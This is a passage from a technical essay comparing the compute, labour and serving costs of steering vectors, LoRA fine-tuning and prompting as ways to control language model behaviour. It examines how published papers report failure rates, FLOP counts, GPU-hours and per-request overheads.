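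Among the retained settings, the gap between the lowest and highest score ranged from 9.6 to 52.6 points. Success could also depend on the direction of steering. For introverted feeling on Qwen3-8B, steering lowered the score from 73.2 to 65.2 but raised it only to 74.9. A developer who wanted to increase this tendency would have to count that vector as a failure, even though it might be acceptable for reducing it.

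### Failure rates for prompts and fine-tuning

Prompts and fine-tuning runs fail too. Hsu and colleagues' refusal-removal prompt failed, and LoRA can fail when the learning rate is badly chosen. But a developer can't get a success rate for the formula from these isolated cases.

Average scores are a poor substitute for failure rates. Suppose that, on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, one method scores 1.8 on half of its concepts and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0.9 on every concept. Both average 0.9, but if a control needs a score of 1 to pass, the first method succeeds half the time and the second never does. To compare failure rates, researchers would have to test every method on the same behaviours with the same pass mark, then publish how many controls passed.

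Even when LoRA and prompting fail equally often, failures add more to LoRA's cost, because each failed LoRA setting wastes a training run.

### What researchers disclose

Hundia and colleagues report a failed attempt that many researchers would leave out. They first tried to make their open-ended training pairs with AxBench's method, which uses an ordinary model response as the example without the behaviour and has a second language model edit the behaviour into it. This works for a concept such as a landmark, which ordinary responses seldom mention, but it worked badly for sycophancy and short-sightedness, which ordinary responses may already show.

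In one example, the model was asked whether it would prefer one chocolate cake today or two in two days. The unedited response was supposed to show patience, but it never chose the two cakes and noted that people often prefer the cake today. Hundia and colleagues dropped this method and used opposing system prompts instead. They mention the change in a footnote and describe the problem in an appendix, but don't report how much compute or time the first method took.

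Conference rules encourage this kind of disclosure but require little detail. *Formatting Instructions For NeurIPS 2026* (NeurIPS, 2026), from one of the largest machine-learning conferences, includes a checklist for authors. In item 8, authors state whether their paper gives enough information about the compute needed to reproduce each experiment. Under the guidelines, they should also disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for instance on "preliminary or failed experiments that didn't make it into the paper".

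Authors can satisfy that last request with one sentence saying that the project used more compute. The guidelines also call for an estimate of total compute, but not for the number of failed attempts, so a reader can't calculate a success rate. The item doesn't cover the authors' working hours.

Enforcement is also light. NeurIPS rejects papers that omit the checklist, but generally not for answering "No" to an item. It accepts papers whose main contribution is understanding a negative result, but sets a high bar for them (NeurIPS, 2026, *Main Track Handbook*). A paper reporting only that a vector failed would probably not meet that bar, so the most realistic place to record the failure is in a paper about vectors that worked. The formula needs only the number of controls attempted and the number that passed.

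### The work of building and maintaining a control

The three methods require different kinds of labour, and some of it recurs.

| Method | To set up | For each behaviour | When the base model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Access to activations, code that adds the vector during serving, storage for vectors | Write or generate contrastive pairs, search for a setting | Check the serving code, compute a new vector, search again |
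| Fine-tuning | Training code, storage for checkpoints | Collect and check example responses, train | Train and test again |
| Prompting | A program that runs regression tests | Write drafts and test questions | Run the tests again, rewrite the prompt if they fail |

Steering is impossible through an interface that only accepts and returns text. With an open model, a researcher can add the steering vector with a hook, a short piece of code that runs whenever the model reaches a given layer. This is easy in a research script but harder in a serving program such as vLLM, which processes many users' requests together and optimises the model's computation for speed. The hook must work with those optimisations and steer only the intended requests.

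LoRA is easier to deploy in this respect because vLLM can load LoRA adapters alongside the base model and apply a different one to each request. Before choosing steering, a developer should check whether their version of the serving program can do the same with steering vectors. If it can't, someone has to modify the program and keep the change working through later updates.

Some developers can avoid the hook. In a Llama-style model, adding one fixed vector at every token is equivalent to adding a bias to a layer's last linear map. If the serving program accepts such a bias, the developer can save the vector with the model's weights. But this steers every token of every request, so it doesn't work for steering only some users' requests or only generated tokens.

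Steering vectors take almost no space to store, since each is only a few thousand numbers, but keeping track of how to use them is harder. Tan and colleagues add the vector at the last token position, while other researchers steer every token, and some rescale their vectors first. A stored vector is therefore usable only with a record of its model, layer, scaling, coefficient and token positions.

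Mistakes in this code can look like failed vectors. A hook at the wrong layer may still produce fluent text with a weak effect, so a developer could discard a good vector. Two simple tests catch many of these mistakes. With a coefficient of zero, the output should match that of the unmodified model. With any other coefficient, the activations at the chosen layer should change by exactly the scaled vector.

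Prompting avoids most of this code but still needs maintenance, such as regression tests. These are a fixed set of questions that a developer reruns after every change to check that the prompt still works. They matter most when another company hosts the model, because that company's updates can change the model's behaviour even if the developer changes nothing.

### Putting a price on labour

Steering papers rarely report working hours, so any estimate of labour cost relies on assumptions, but even a rough estimate shows how much labour can matter. If a GPU-hour costs $3 and an engineer's hour costs $100, the 5 GPU-hours that Hundia and colleagues allocate to each combination of model, behaviour and method cost $15, the same as nine minutes of an engineer's work. Hsu and colleagues' coefficient search on Llama-3.1-70B, which took nearly three hours on one processor, costs about as much as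 five minutes of work.

At these prices, a shortcut that saves 4 GPU-hours saves $12, but it raises the total cost if it takes an engineer more than about seven extra minutes per control. If an engineer spends eight hours making a hook work in a serving program, that costs $800, as much as 267 GPU-hours or 53 of Hundia and colleagues' allocations. A developer who makes one control for a small model should therefore worry more about labour than the size of the sweep. Compute matters more for very large models and for searches that run many times without supervision.

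Labour also makes failures more expensive. If an attempt takes $15 of compute and one hour of work at $100, it costs $115. A working control then costs about $133 if 13 in 15 attempts succeed, and $345 if 5 in 15 do. With compute alone, the figures would be about $17 and $45. Including labour leaves the ratio between them unchanged but raises the difference from $28 to $212.

### How coding agents change the estimate

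Coding agents, language models that write and run software, can do much of this work, such as writing a hook, a training script or regression tests, or running a sweep overnight. They help most with the methods that need the most code, so they probably make steering and fine-tuning cheaper relative to prompting.

In an invented example, a steering vector takes eight hours of coding and two hours of reading outputs and making decisions, while a prompt takes one hour of coding and the same two hours of reading and decisions. If an agent cuts coding time by 90%, steering falls from 10 hours to 2.8 and prompting from 3 hours to 2.1. The difference shrinks from seven hours to less than one, and most of the time left for each method is spent reading outputs and making decisions.

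That remaining work is hard to hand over entirely to an agent. Hundia and colleagues' first training pairs were fluent and on topic, but the two responses in each pair didn't really differ in the behaviour. An agent might notice this if asked to check, but someone would first have to decide what counts as a real difference. An engineer also has to review the agent's code, because a misplaced hook still produces plausible text.

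Agents' fees also belong in the total cost. An unattended agent can make many more attempts, so there may be more failures, each taking less labour. Its logs can record every attempt, which would make success rates easier to report.

Published papers may not show how much labour agents save. In its handbook, NeurIPS expects authors to describe their use of agents when it is an important, original or non-standard part of the method, but exempts basic code assistance. Using an agent to write an ordinary steering hook would probably be exempt. A reader who built the same hook by hand could need far more hours than the researchers did.

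## What FLOP and GPU-hour figures for deriving a control include

Researchers often cite the compute used to derive a control as evidence that it needs few resources. They report this compute in FLOP, which count arithmetic operations, or in GPU-hours, which measure how long a graphics processor was occupied. For the same work, the two units can give results that differ by a factor of several hundred. Researchers also differ in what they count, so readers can rarely compare two published figures directly.

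### Counting the arithmetic

A model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP to read or generate one token, because each weight requires one multiplication and one addition. This estimate leaves out the attention computation that grows with text length, which is small for texts of a few hundred tokens.

Training adds a backward pass, which computes two kinds of gradient at every layer. The activation gradients carry the error to the layer below, and the weight gradients are used to update the layer's own weights. Each kind takes about 2N FLOP per token, so full fine-tuning takes about 6N, including the forward pass.

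LoRA doesn't require weight gradients for the frozen weights, but it still requires activation gradients. If a layer computes y = (W + BA)x and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to y, the gradient to pass down is Wᵀg + AᵀBᵀg. The first term uses the whole frozen matrix W. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix and a rank of 8, this term takes 32 million FLOP per token and the second takes 128,000. LoRA therefore takes about 2N FLOP forwards and 2N backwards, or 4N in total. *DATE-LM* (2025) uses the same estimates of 2N, 4N and 6N.

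The ratio of 4N to 6N matches a figure in Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret*, which puts LoRA at about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning. In the experiments behind the guide, a well-configured LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning, so the 67% compares the two at similar quality.

Training a single steering vector at a late layer takes less. The gradients only have to travel from the output down to the layer where the vector is added, because nothing below it is being trained. For layer ℓ of a model with L layers, the total per token is about

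2N + 2N × (L − ℓ)/L

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, which gives these figures:

| Task | FLOP per token |
|---|---|
| Reading or generating text | 2N |
| Training a vector at layer 24 | 2.5N |
| Training a vector at layer 8 | 3.5N |
| Training LoRA at every layer | 4N |
| Full fine-tuning | 6N |

An experimenter who makes several passes over the same examples can save more compute. The layers below the vector produce the same activations on every pass, so the experimenter can store them during the first pass and start each later pass at layer 24. Later passes take about N FLOP per token, a quarter of LoRA's figure.

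These savings come from the vector's position, not its small size. Gröger and colleagues trained vectors at every layer, with about 230 times fewer trainable parameters than their LoRA. Backpropagation still had to run through almost the whole model, so each training token took about 4N FLOP with either method.

The number of tokens can matter more than the FLOP per token. The table applies the estimates to a 9-billion-parameter model. It uses sizes from earlier sections and assumes 200 tokens for each multiple-choice question and each sweep response.

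| Work | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means vector from 600 forward passes | 120,000 | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| AxBench's shortest LoRA run | 100,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| The same run with full fine-tuning | 100,000 | 5.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Open-ended sweep of 3,520 responses | 704,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ |

The LoRA run takes less than twice as much arithmetic as deriving the vector, and the sweep takes about 3.5 times as much as the LoRA run. Deriving the vector needs little compute because it avoids the backward pass, but that may not be true of steering as a whole once the sweep is included.

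### Why published FLOP counts disagree

Some papers count less compute for LoRA. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025), which presents a steering-based method, puts the cost of the backward pass at twice the forward cost of the parts being updated. For LoRA, those parts are the small adapter matrices, so the total is about 2N. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also treats the cost of LoRA's backward pass as negligible when the adapter is small. For full fine-tuning, it sets the backward cost equal to the forward cost, which gives a total of 4N instead of 6N.

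Both papers leave out the activation gradients that pass through the frozen weights. Their estimate for LoRA would be about right for an adapter near the output but is half the true figure for adapters at every layer. This error understates the compute LoRA needs, so it would favour LoRA in a comparison with steering.

A second disagreement is over the unit itself, since FLOP have no formal, universal definition (*Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*, 2022). *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* (2021) explains the most common difference. Multiplying two lists of n numbers pairwise and adding up the results takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions, or 2n − 1 operations. But many processors can do a multiplication and an addition in one step, and some authors count each such step as one operation, which gives n.

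*Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026), for example, includes LoRA's activation gradients but counts the pass through a frozen matrix as d_in × d_out operations, half the number used here. A paper that used this count and omitted the activation gradients would report about N FLOP per token for LoRA, a quarter of the usual figure. Before comparing FLOP figures from two papers, a reader should check how each counts a forward pass.

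### Reported times and their boundaries

Steering papers more often report time, and the times vary widely. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AUSteer, which rescales at most 100 individual numbers in the model's activations. To choose them, AUSteer runs the model on pairs of good and bad answers and finds the numbers that are most consistently higher, or lower, for the good ones. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs at several layers to find features that are active together and point in similar directions, then averages these features into one steering vector per layer.

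| Reported figure | Model and processor | Work included | Work left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues: 14 min 41 s | Gemma-2-9B, one H100 | Processing 6,700 pairs for seven tasks | Making the pairs, sweep, evaluation |
| Feng and colleagues: about 15 min | Llama-3.3-70B compressed to 4 bits, 40 GB of memory | Processing 1,000 pairs for one task | Making the pairs, sweep, evaluation |
| Saadatinia and colleagues: about 38 s | Gemma-2-2B, one A100 | Finding the features with 500 examples | Training the SAEs, coefficient sweep, judging |
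| Hundia and colleagues: 5 hours allocated | Models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, A100 | Building the vector, generating responses, evaluating them | Compute used by the judge, which ran elsewhere |

The two total times for AUSteer are almost equal, but they cover different numbers of pairs. Gemma-2-9B took about 0.13 seconds per pair and the 70B model about 0.9 seconds, roughly seven times as long, which is close to the ratio of the models' sizes. A reader who saw only the totals might conclude that model size hardly affects the time.

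Neither time includes the search for settings. AUSteer has two settings, the number of activations to rescale and the strength, and Feng and colleagues tried values from 1 to 100 for both. They also recommend a faster search on 50 to 100 validation examples, which takes about five minutes on an H100 for one multiple-choice task. At 0.13 seconds per pair, processing that task's 1,000 pairs would take about 2.2 minutes, so the fast search probably takes longer than the derivation, although the two timings may come from different models. On Llama-2-7B, average accuracy over five tasks was nearly the same after the fast search (61.03%) as after the full one (61.34%).

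The 38 seconds for CircuitSteer is an average over 12 runs, but it also covers only one step. Saadatinia and colleagues downloaded SAEs that others had trained, and the compute for that training can be spread across many behaviours. They then swept the coefficient from −4 to 2. They used an LLM judge and read samples themselves to decide which outputs were fluent enough to count.

Most of the 474-fold difference between five hours and 38 seconds disappears if only derivation is counted, so the ratio is almost useless for comparing the two methods. AUSteer used two forward passes per pair, at about 0.066 seconds per pass. At that rate, the 600 passes behind one of Hundia and colleagues' multiple-choice vectors would take about 40 seconds on an H100, and perhaps a minute or two on an A100.

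### From FLOP to GPU-hours

FLOP and GPU-hours give very different results for the same sweep. The 3,520 responses in Hundia and colleagues' open-ended sweep take about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, so in five hours it could perform 5.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 440 times as much.

The five hours also cover work other than the sweep, but it adds little computation. Hundia and colleagues plotted test scores at every layer, which takes another 22 × 32 = 704 responses. Generating 256 training responses and running the model over them again adds the equivalent of 512 more. Even with this work included, the allocation allows about 330 times the arithmetic required.

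Most of the difference could come from low utilisation. *The Framework Tax* (2023) defines utilisation as the FLOP per second a processor achieves, divided by its theoretical peak. It is very low when a model generates one response at a time, because the processor must read all the weights from memory for every new token. The weights of a 9B model at 16 bits take up 18 GB. An A100 with 40 GB of memory reads about 1,555 GB per second, so each token takes at least 11.6 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes less than 0.06 milliseconds, and the processor waits for data the rest of the time.

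Generating several responses together improves this, because the processor can read each weight once and use it for all of them. The table shows the limits that memory speed and peak arithmetic set for the whole sweep, and real software runs slower than these limits.

| Responses generated together | Shortest possible time | Highest possible utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 hours | 0.5% |
| 8 | 17 minutes | 4% |
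| 32 | 4 minutes | 16% |
| 200 | 41 seconds | about 100% |

A sweep is hard to run in very large batches because each combination of layer and coefficient has only 32 validation prompts. A batch of 200 would have to mix settings, so the steering code would have to apply a different vector or coefficient to each response. Simpler code that applies one setting to the whole batch is limited in practice to batches of 32.

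Reading text is usually more efficient than generating it, but short prompts run one at a time can leave most of the processor's capacity unused. Feng and colleagues used a batch size of one. If their examples averaged 100 tokens, the arithmetic for each pass would take about 2 milliseconds at the H100's peak rate, and reading the weights would take between 5 and 9 milliseconds, depending on the version of the processor. The measured time was 66 milliseconds. The rest presumably went to software overhead, such as starting each operation and copying the activations out of the model. On the 100-token assumption, utilisation was about 3%.

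The GPU can also sit idle during judging. Hundia and colleagues scored responses with GPT-4o-mini, which runs on OpenAI's computers, and the open-ended sweep needed 7,040 scores. If each score took one second and the program requested them one at a time while holding the GPU, the A100 would be idle for almost two hours. That idle time and the 2.3 hours spent generating responses one at a time would account for more than four of the five hours. With batches of 32 and 32 simultaneous judge requests, the same work could in principle take about eight minutes.

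It is unclear which of these is closer to what happened, because five hours is the time Hundia and colleagues allocated, not a measured running time. They give the same round number for every model and method, even though some of their vectors take more work to build than others. The allocation is a reasonable guide to what someone might book on a shared cluster, but it could be far more than the compute the method needs.

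GPU-hours also depend on where the judge runs, so two identical searches could have very different figures if one group ran its own judge and the other paid for an outside one. Herbster and colleagues ran their own judge on four GPUs, so a GPU-hour figure for their sweep would include the judging. Hundia and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and its compute appears in their costs as a fee, if at all.

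### What makes a comparison valid

Before steering vectors became common, *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) argued that no single measure is enough to compare the efficiency of models. It compared models by number of parameters, FLOP and speed, and found that the ranking could reverse from one measure to another. A Universal Transformer, for instance, reuses the same weights at every layer, so it has few parameters for its depth but does as much arithmetic as a model with separate weights. The paper also concludes that authors can mislead readers, perhaps without knowing it, by reporting only the favourable measures.

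Steering papers also report measures that favour their methods. Feng and colleagues emphasise that AUSteer changes at most 100 activations, while earlier methods change hundreds or thousands. Changing fewer activations may be an advantage if it reduces side effects, but it doesn't reduce the time needed to derive the control. SADI, an earlier method that steers whole attention heads, took exactly as long as AUSteer to process the same pairs.

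For derivation alone, that comparison is sound. Feng and colleagues ran AUSteer, SADI and ITI on the same model, pairs and type of processor, all with a batch size of one. ITI was the slowest, at 18 minutes 39 seconds. On Gemma-2-9B, the better of AUSteer's two variants averaged 83.96% over five tasks, compared with 82.05% for SADI and 81.17% for ITI. AUSteer scored higher without taking longer, so comparing derivation times doesn't require matching the methods' quality first. The comparison doesn't show which method takes the least time overall, since it leaves out each method's sweep.

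Methods that differ in both score and compute should be compared at a target quality. Saadatinia and colleagues say that finding CircuitSteer's features takes about as long as extracting difference-in-means vectors from the same data. But on Gemma-2-2B, the difference-in-means vectors never reduced sycophancy by 0.02 or more, the study's threshold for an effect, while keeping the text acceptably fluent. CircuitSteer lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer by 0.057. The similar derivation times therefore don't make the two methods equally efficient for a developer who needs that reduction. The main comparison may have been unfair to difference-in-means because it applied those vectors only at the last three layers, which are rarely the best place to steer. But the vectors also failed on this task when Saadatinia and colleagues applied them at CircuitSteer's layers.

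Dehghani and colleagues warn that a method that reaches a given quality faster than another on one model may not be faster on a different model or for a slightly higher target. In one of their examples, an image classifier trained on a short schedule improved faster than one on a long schedule but finished with lower accuracy. They also reject claims that a method is almost as good as a rival with much less training compute, because nobody may have tuned the rival to use less. The same objection applies to LoRA. AxBench's shortest LoRA run on the 9B model made 12 passes over the data, and if three had been enough to reach the target, the training compute would fall by three quarters.

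The hardware has to match too, because no single factor converts hours on one processor to hours on another. The faster version of the H100 has about 3.2 times the A100's peak arithmetic rate but only about 2.2 times its memory speed. Moving to an H100 could therefore speed up a large training run more than it speeds up generating single responses. As a result, steering might take fewer GPU-hours than LoRA on an A100 but more on an H100.

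FLOP counts don't depend on the hardware, so they are useful for comparing the arithmetic of two methods on the same model, as long as both counts cover the same steps and follow the same counting rules. They are a poor guide to rental cost, which depends on time. The most reusable figures are the numbers of tokens read, generated and trained on, because a reader can convert them to FLOP with one counting rule and estimate the time on any processor. If a report gives only a single total for the whole project, a reader can't separate derivation from search or recalculate the total with a different judge.

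### When rough figures are enough

Such precision is unnecessary for some comparisons because the amounts of compute differ by orders of magnitude. Agrawal and colleagues used 24,000 rollouts for reinforcement learning on Qwen3 8B. If each rollout had 1,000 tokens, and every token took 2N FLOP to generate and 6N to train on, the total would be about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is about 700 times the arithmetic for the difference-in-means vector from 600 forward passes. Even if the short passes ran at 3% utilisation and the reinforcement learning at 30%, the reinforcement learning would still take about 70 times as long on the same processor, so no plausible change in counting rules would reverse the order.

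The reply is weaker for a comparison of LoRA with a swept steering vector. Thirty LoRA runs would be enough to cover AxBench's grid for the 9B model. At the shortest length AxBench uses, they take about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, 8.5 times as much as the sweep of 3,520 responses. At 30% utilisation, those runs would take about 19 minutes on an A100, excluding validation. The sweep could take as little as four minutes if the model generated responses in batches of 32, but at least 2.3 hours if it generated them one at a time. The sweep could therefore be faster or slower than the LoRA runs depending on batch size, so the difference in FLOP doesn't determine which search would use more GPU-hours.

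## Running cost per request, and why published overheads disagree

Published estimates of a control's running cost per request seem to conflict. A 100-token steering prompt adds an overhead of 83.57% in one analysis, while the overhead of prompts of up to 400 tokens is negligible in another. Most of the gap comes from differences in the length of the rest of the request and in which stage of the request each analysis counts.

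### What each control adds

To answer a request, a language model first processes all the prompt's tokens together, which is called prefill, and then generates the response one token at a time, which is called decode. Each layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token, and later tokens use these vectors to attend to it. The model keeps the vectors in memory, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process earlier tokens again.

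The table shows what each control adds, where n is the number of entries in an activation vector (4,096 in a typical 7-billion-parameter model).

| Control | Added in prefill | Added for each generated token |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt of S tokens | Reading S more tokens | Attending to S more tokens |
| Steering vector at every token | n additions per token | n additions |
| Steering vector at four prompt tokens | 4n additions | Nothing |
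| LoRA kept separate from the weights | Two small matrix products per token for each adapted matrix | The same |
| LoRA merged into the weights | Nothing | Nothing |

The figures for steering assume that the developer has already multiplied the vector by its coefficient. To merge a LoRA, the developer computes W + BA once and replaces W with the result. A single LoRA-adapted model then has no extra latency, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026). If the LoRA stays separate, its share of the arithmetic is roughly its parameter count divided by the model's. For Gröger and colleagues' LoRA on Qwen2.5-1.5B, that is 9.2 million divided by 1.5 billion, or about 0.6%.

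### Two estimates for a steering prompt

Zhengxuan Wu, the first author of AxBench, argues in *On representation steering* (2025) that claims that steering is very efficient usually have no good basis. He points out that requests now often run to thousands of tokens, so a steering prompt of 50 to 400 tokens is a tiny part of the total. Vectors and adapters are light too, but they need extra checkpoints and integration work. He therefore wants researchers to quantify efficiency and start from a prompting baseline.

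Bao and colleagues accept that context length matters, but they also count prefill, which Wu's compute formula leaves out. For a model with L layers, an instruction of P tokens and a steering prompt of S tokens, they estimate:

unsteered prefill = L(24n²P + 2nP²)

added by the steering prompt = SL(24n² + 2n(2P + S))

The terms with n² cover the weight matrices, and the others cover attention. The paper's example is Llama-2-7B with a 20-token instruction and a 100-token steering prompt, close to the average lengths in its AxBench experiments. The paper reports a prefill overhead of 83.57%, although its formula gives 83.37%.

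This percentage is the steering prompt's share of the total prefill computation, so it is close to the prompt's share of the tokens (100 of 120). Measured against the unsteered prefill, the prompt adds about 500%, so the model does six times as much arithmetic before it starts to answer. For decode, Bao and colleagues divide by the unsteered computation and find that the prompt adds 0.41% per token. Applying a vector at every token adds about 0.00003% in either stage. Their summary table therefore mixes two denominators, and the one used for prefill makes the overhead of prompting look smaller than it would if they divided by the unsteered computation.

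When a 16,000-token prompt replaces the 20-token instruction, the prefill overhead falls to 0.77%, and the choice of denominator hardly matters. The next table applies their formulas to whole requests, including decode.

| Tokens in the user's prompt | Tokens in the response | Arithmetic added by a 100-token steering prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 128 | 68% |
| 2,000 | 500 | 4.2% |
| 16,000 | 500 | 0.8% |

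Both conclusions are therefore reasonable for the requests each analysis covers. A steering prompt that greatly lengthens a short question adds proportionally very little to a long document. Developers can tell which case applies to them from the lengths of their own requests.

### Errors in the decode figures

Wu's conclusion about decode is sounder than his numbers. With C tokens of context, and d_k and d_v for the widths of the key and value vectors, Wu gives the overhead of a steering prompt as

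S(2d_k + d_v) / [C(2d_k + d_v) + 4n²]

He sets n to 4,096 and both widths to 64. For a 50-token prompt in a 512-token context, the numerator is 9,600 and the denominator is about 67.2 million. This gives 0.014%, but his table lists 0.20%. The comparison below repeats the calculation at his other context lengths and adds the result of Bao and colleagues' decode formula.

| Context | Wu's table | Wu's formula | Bao and colleagues' formula |
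|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 0.20% | 0.014% | 0.20% |
| 4,096 tokens | 0.03% | 0.014% | 0.18% |
| 16,384 tokens | 0.008% | 0.014% | 0.12% |

The result of Wu's formula barely changes with context length, because the 4n² term is much larger than the rest of the denominator. But the values in his table fall almost in proportion to context length, as if attention took a fixed 2% or so of the model's arithmetic. His text gives a third figure for the longest context, 0.0001%, which is 80 times smaller than the table's.

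The width of 64 is also wrong for the model he describes. A 7-billion-parameter model such as Llama-2-7B has 32 attention heads, each with keys and values of width 128, so each token has 4,096 key entries and 4,096 value entries per layer. Some newer models share keys and values between heads, but Llama-3.1-8B still stores 1,024 of each. Using 64 makes attention look much too small. Wu's denominator also omits the feed-forward layers, which make up two-thirds of the weight arithmetic in Bao and colleagues' count. This omission makes the overhead look too large, which partly cancels the error from using 64.

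Even with the better formula, a 400-token prompt adds only 1.0% to 1.6% to decode at these context lengths. For a 100-token prompt, Wu's table lists 0.39% at 512 tokens, and Bao and colleagues calculate 0.41% for a shorter context. The two analyses largely agree about decode in short contexts, so their headline figures differ mainly because only one includes prefill.

A steering prompt also uses memory. Its share of the KV cache equals its share of the tokens, so 100 tokens in a context of 4,096 take up 2.4%. Wu gives roughly this figure in his analysis, but his closing section puts the overhead of a 50–400-token prompt below 0.06% for both compute and the KV cache. On Llama-2-7B at 16 bits, the keys and values of 100 tokens occupy about 52 MB, while a steering vector occupies 8 KB. If a server stores a separate copy of the prompt's keys and values for each of 100 simultaneous requests, they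 take up 5.2 GB that could have held more requests. Many servers avoid this by letting requests share one copy.

### A ratio that is true but immaterial

Bao and colleagues also report that their four-token vector takes 1/37 of the compute of a vector applied at every token. The ratio is correct because, with a 20-token instruction and a 128-token response, the ordinary vector acts on 148 tokens, and 148/4 is 37.

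The ordinary vector takes about 606,000 additions and the four-token vector about 16,000, while the whole request takes about 1.9 trillion operations. Switching to the four-token vector therefore saves about 0.00003% of the arithmetic. A developer could still prefer it because the steering code doesn't have to run during decode, and running that code can affect speed far more than the additions do.

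### Measured times

Herbster and colleagues timed steering on Llama-3.3-70B. They used four H100 GPUs, ran 80 prompts one at a time and let the model generate up to 2,048 tokens for each.

| Condition | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|
| No steering | 60.88 |
| Fixed coefficient | 60.62 |
| Move to a fixed target | 60.84 |
| Mirror across the boundary | 61.29 |

The range is about 1%, and the unsteered model was slower than two of the steered ones, so the differences are most likely noise. Steering raised peak memory by only 0.3 GB, from 141.7 GB. Steering a model split across processors needn't add forward passes either. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering code for split models that keeps the KV cache usable and runs the model only once per token.

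Other implementations are slower. On Gemma-2-9B with one request at a time, Feng and colleagues measured 0.45 seconds per sample without steering, 0.46 with AUSteer, 0.47 with SADI and 0.50 with ITI. Over all seven tasks, ITI took 12% longer than the unsteered model and AUSteer 3% longer. AUSteer changes so few activations that the added arithmetic can't account for even a 3% slowdown. The extra time is either noise or overhead from the software that makes the changes.

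*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) reports a larger slowdown. Activation steering took about 15 milliseconds per token on an H100, compared with 10 without it, and the gap was wider with 16 requests at once. An extra 5 milliseconds per token would have raised Herbster and colleagues' times by 8%, an increase they would easily have noticed. Both results can be correct if the delay depends on the steering code and the model, so developers should time their own code before relying on either.

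The paper proposes cache steering as an alternative, which changes the stored keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt. It ran almost as fast as the unsteered model, but it may give weaker control. In Bao and colleagues' test on ten AxBench concepts with Qwen2.5-32B, it scored 0.180, while a trained vector applied at every token scored 0.919. They used the original paper's strength settings without tuning them, so cache steering could probably do somewhat better.

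SAEs can add more time because some methods run the encoder and decoder while the model generates. Using one decoder row as a fixed vector is no slower than using any other vector. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) measured the slowdown from running SAEs on diffusion language models, which produce text by refining many tokens over a series of steps. Running SAEs made generation 5% to 51% slower, while adding a contrastive vector made it 0% to 3% slower on the two small models with detailed timings. The 51% came from a model of about 7 billion parameters with SAEs at four layers. Judging by parameter count, those SAEs add only about 8% to the arithmetic, so FLOP predict time poorly here too.

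FLOP counts can also be a poor guide to how much a prompt slows a response. For a single request to a 9-billion-parameter model on an A100, reading the weights from memory takes at least 11.6 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for 120 prompt tokens takes about 7 milliseconds at the peak rate. Adding a 100-token steering prompt to a 20-token prompt could therefore leave prefill time about the same, despite requiring six times the arithmetic. If a steering hook added 5 milliseconds to each of 128 generated tokens, it would delay the response by 0.64 seconds. The prompt would then be faster than the steering vector, even though it adds about two million times as much arithmetic.

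On a busy server, the prompt does take up processor time. Processing its 100 tokens takes almost 6 milliseconds on an A100 running at peak arithmetic speed. If the server decodes 32 requests together, each 128-token response uses at least 46 milliseconds of processor time, so the prompt adds roughly 12%.

### Batches that mix different controls

A developer who wants every user to get the same less sycophantic model can merge one LoRA into the weights and serve the result like any other model. Merging doesn't work if requests in the same batch need different controls, for example because users choose their own style. Each request then needs its own adapter, vector or prompt.

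Separate LoRA adapters can slow down a batch considerably. *LoRazor* (2026) measured how long one decode step took with 256 requests as the number of different adapters among them varied.

| Model | 8 adapters | 128 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.91 ms | 48.82 ms |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 35.72 ms | 80.04 ms |

Decode took about 2.2 times as long with 128 adapters, even though the number of requests was the same. This was partly because the serving framework reserved processor capacity for each adapter as if it had to handle all 256 requests, when the average was two. Reserving only what each adapter needed cut the time spent on LoRA by about 28% at 128 adapters, so better software removes some of the overhead but far from all of it.

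The overhead is much smaller with few adapters. *EpiLoRA* (2026) describes serving code in which one adapter adds only a few percent to a layer's time when the model decodes 1 to 16 tokens together. With 32 different rank-64 adapters, the code had 5% to 9% higher throughput than the best configuration of vLLM on seven of nine combinations of processor and model. Its advantage per layer shrank with more adapters in the batch.

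Steering vectors should in principle be easier to mix in a batch than LoRAs, because the server only has to look up and add one vector per request. The vectors are also much smaller. 128 vectors of 4,096 numbers occupy about 1 MB, while 128 copies of Gröger and colleagues' LoRA for a 1.5-billion-parameter model would occupy about 2.4 GB. But size doesn't establish serving speed, and the timing evidence doesn't settle the question. Herbster and colleagues explicitly make no claim about batched serving, and the wider gap at 16 requests in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* suggests that simple steering code may get relatively slower in batches.

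Using different prompts for different requests needs no special code, because a serving program already handles different text in every request. Each prompt still takes prefill time and memory.

### Prompt caching and its price

A server can avoid most of the prefill for a steering prompt by storing the prompt's keys and values and reusing them in later requests. This is called prompt caching or prefix caching, and it works only if the new request begins with exactly the same text. The model must still attend to the cached tokens during decode, so a 100-token prompt in a short context adds about 0.4% overhead.

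Developers who use a hosted model pay for tokens instead of processor time, and input tokens usually cost less than output tokens. *As Expected?* (2026) weights an output token at 1, an uncached input token at 0.125 and a cached one at 0.025. These weights are the researchers' assumptions, not any provider's prices. To show how much the unit matters, the table applies the weights to the three requests from earlier, with only the 100-token steering prompt cached.

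| User's prompt and response | Added to the price, uncached | Added to the price, cached |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 128 tokens | 9.6% | 1.9% |
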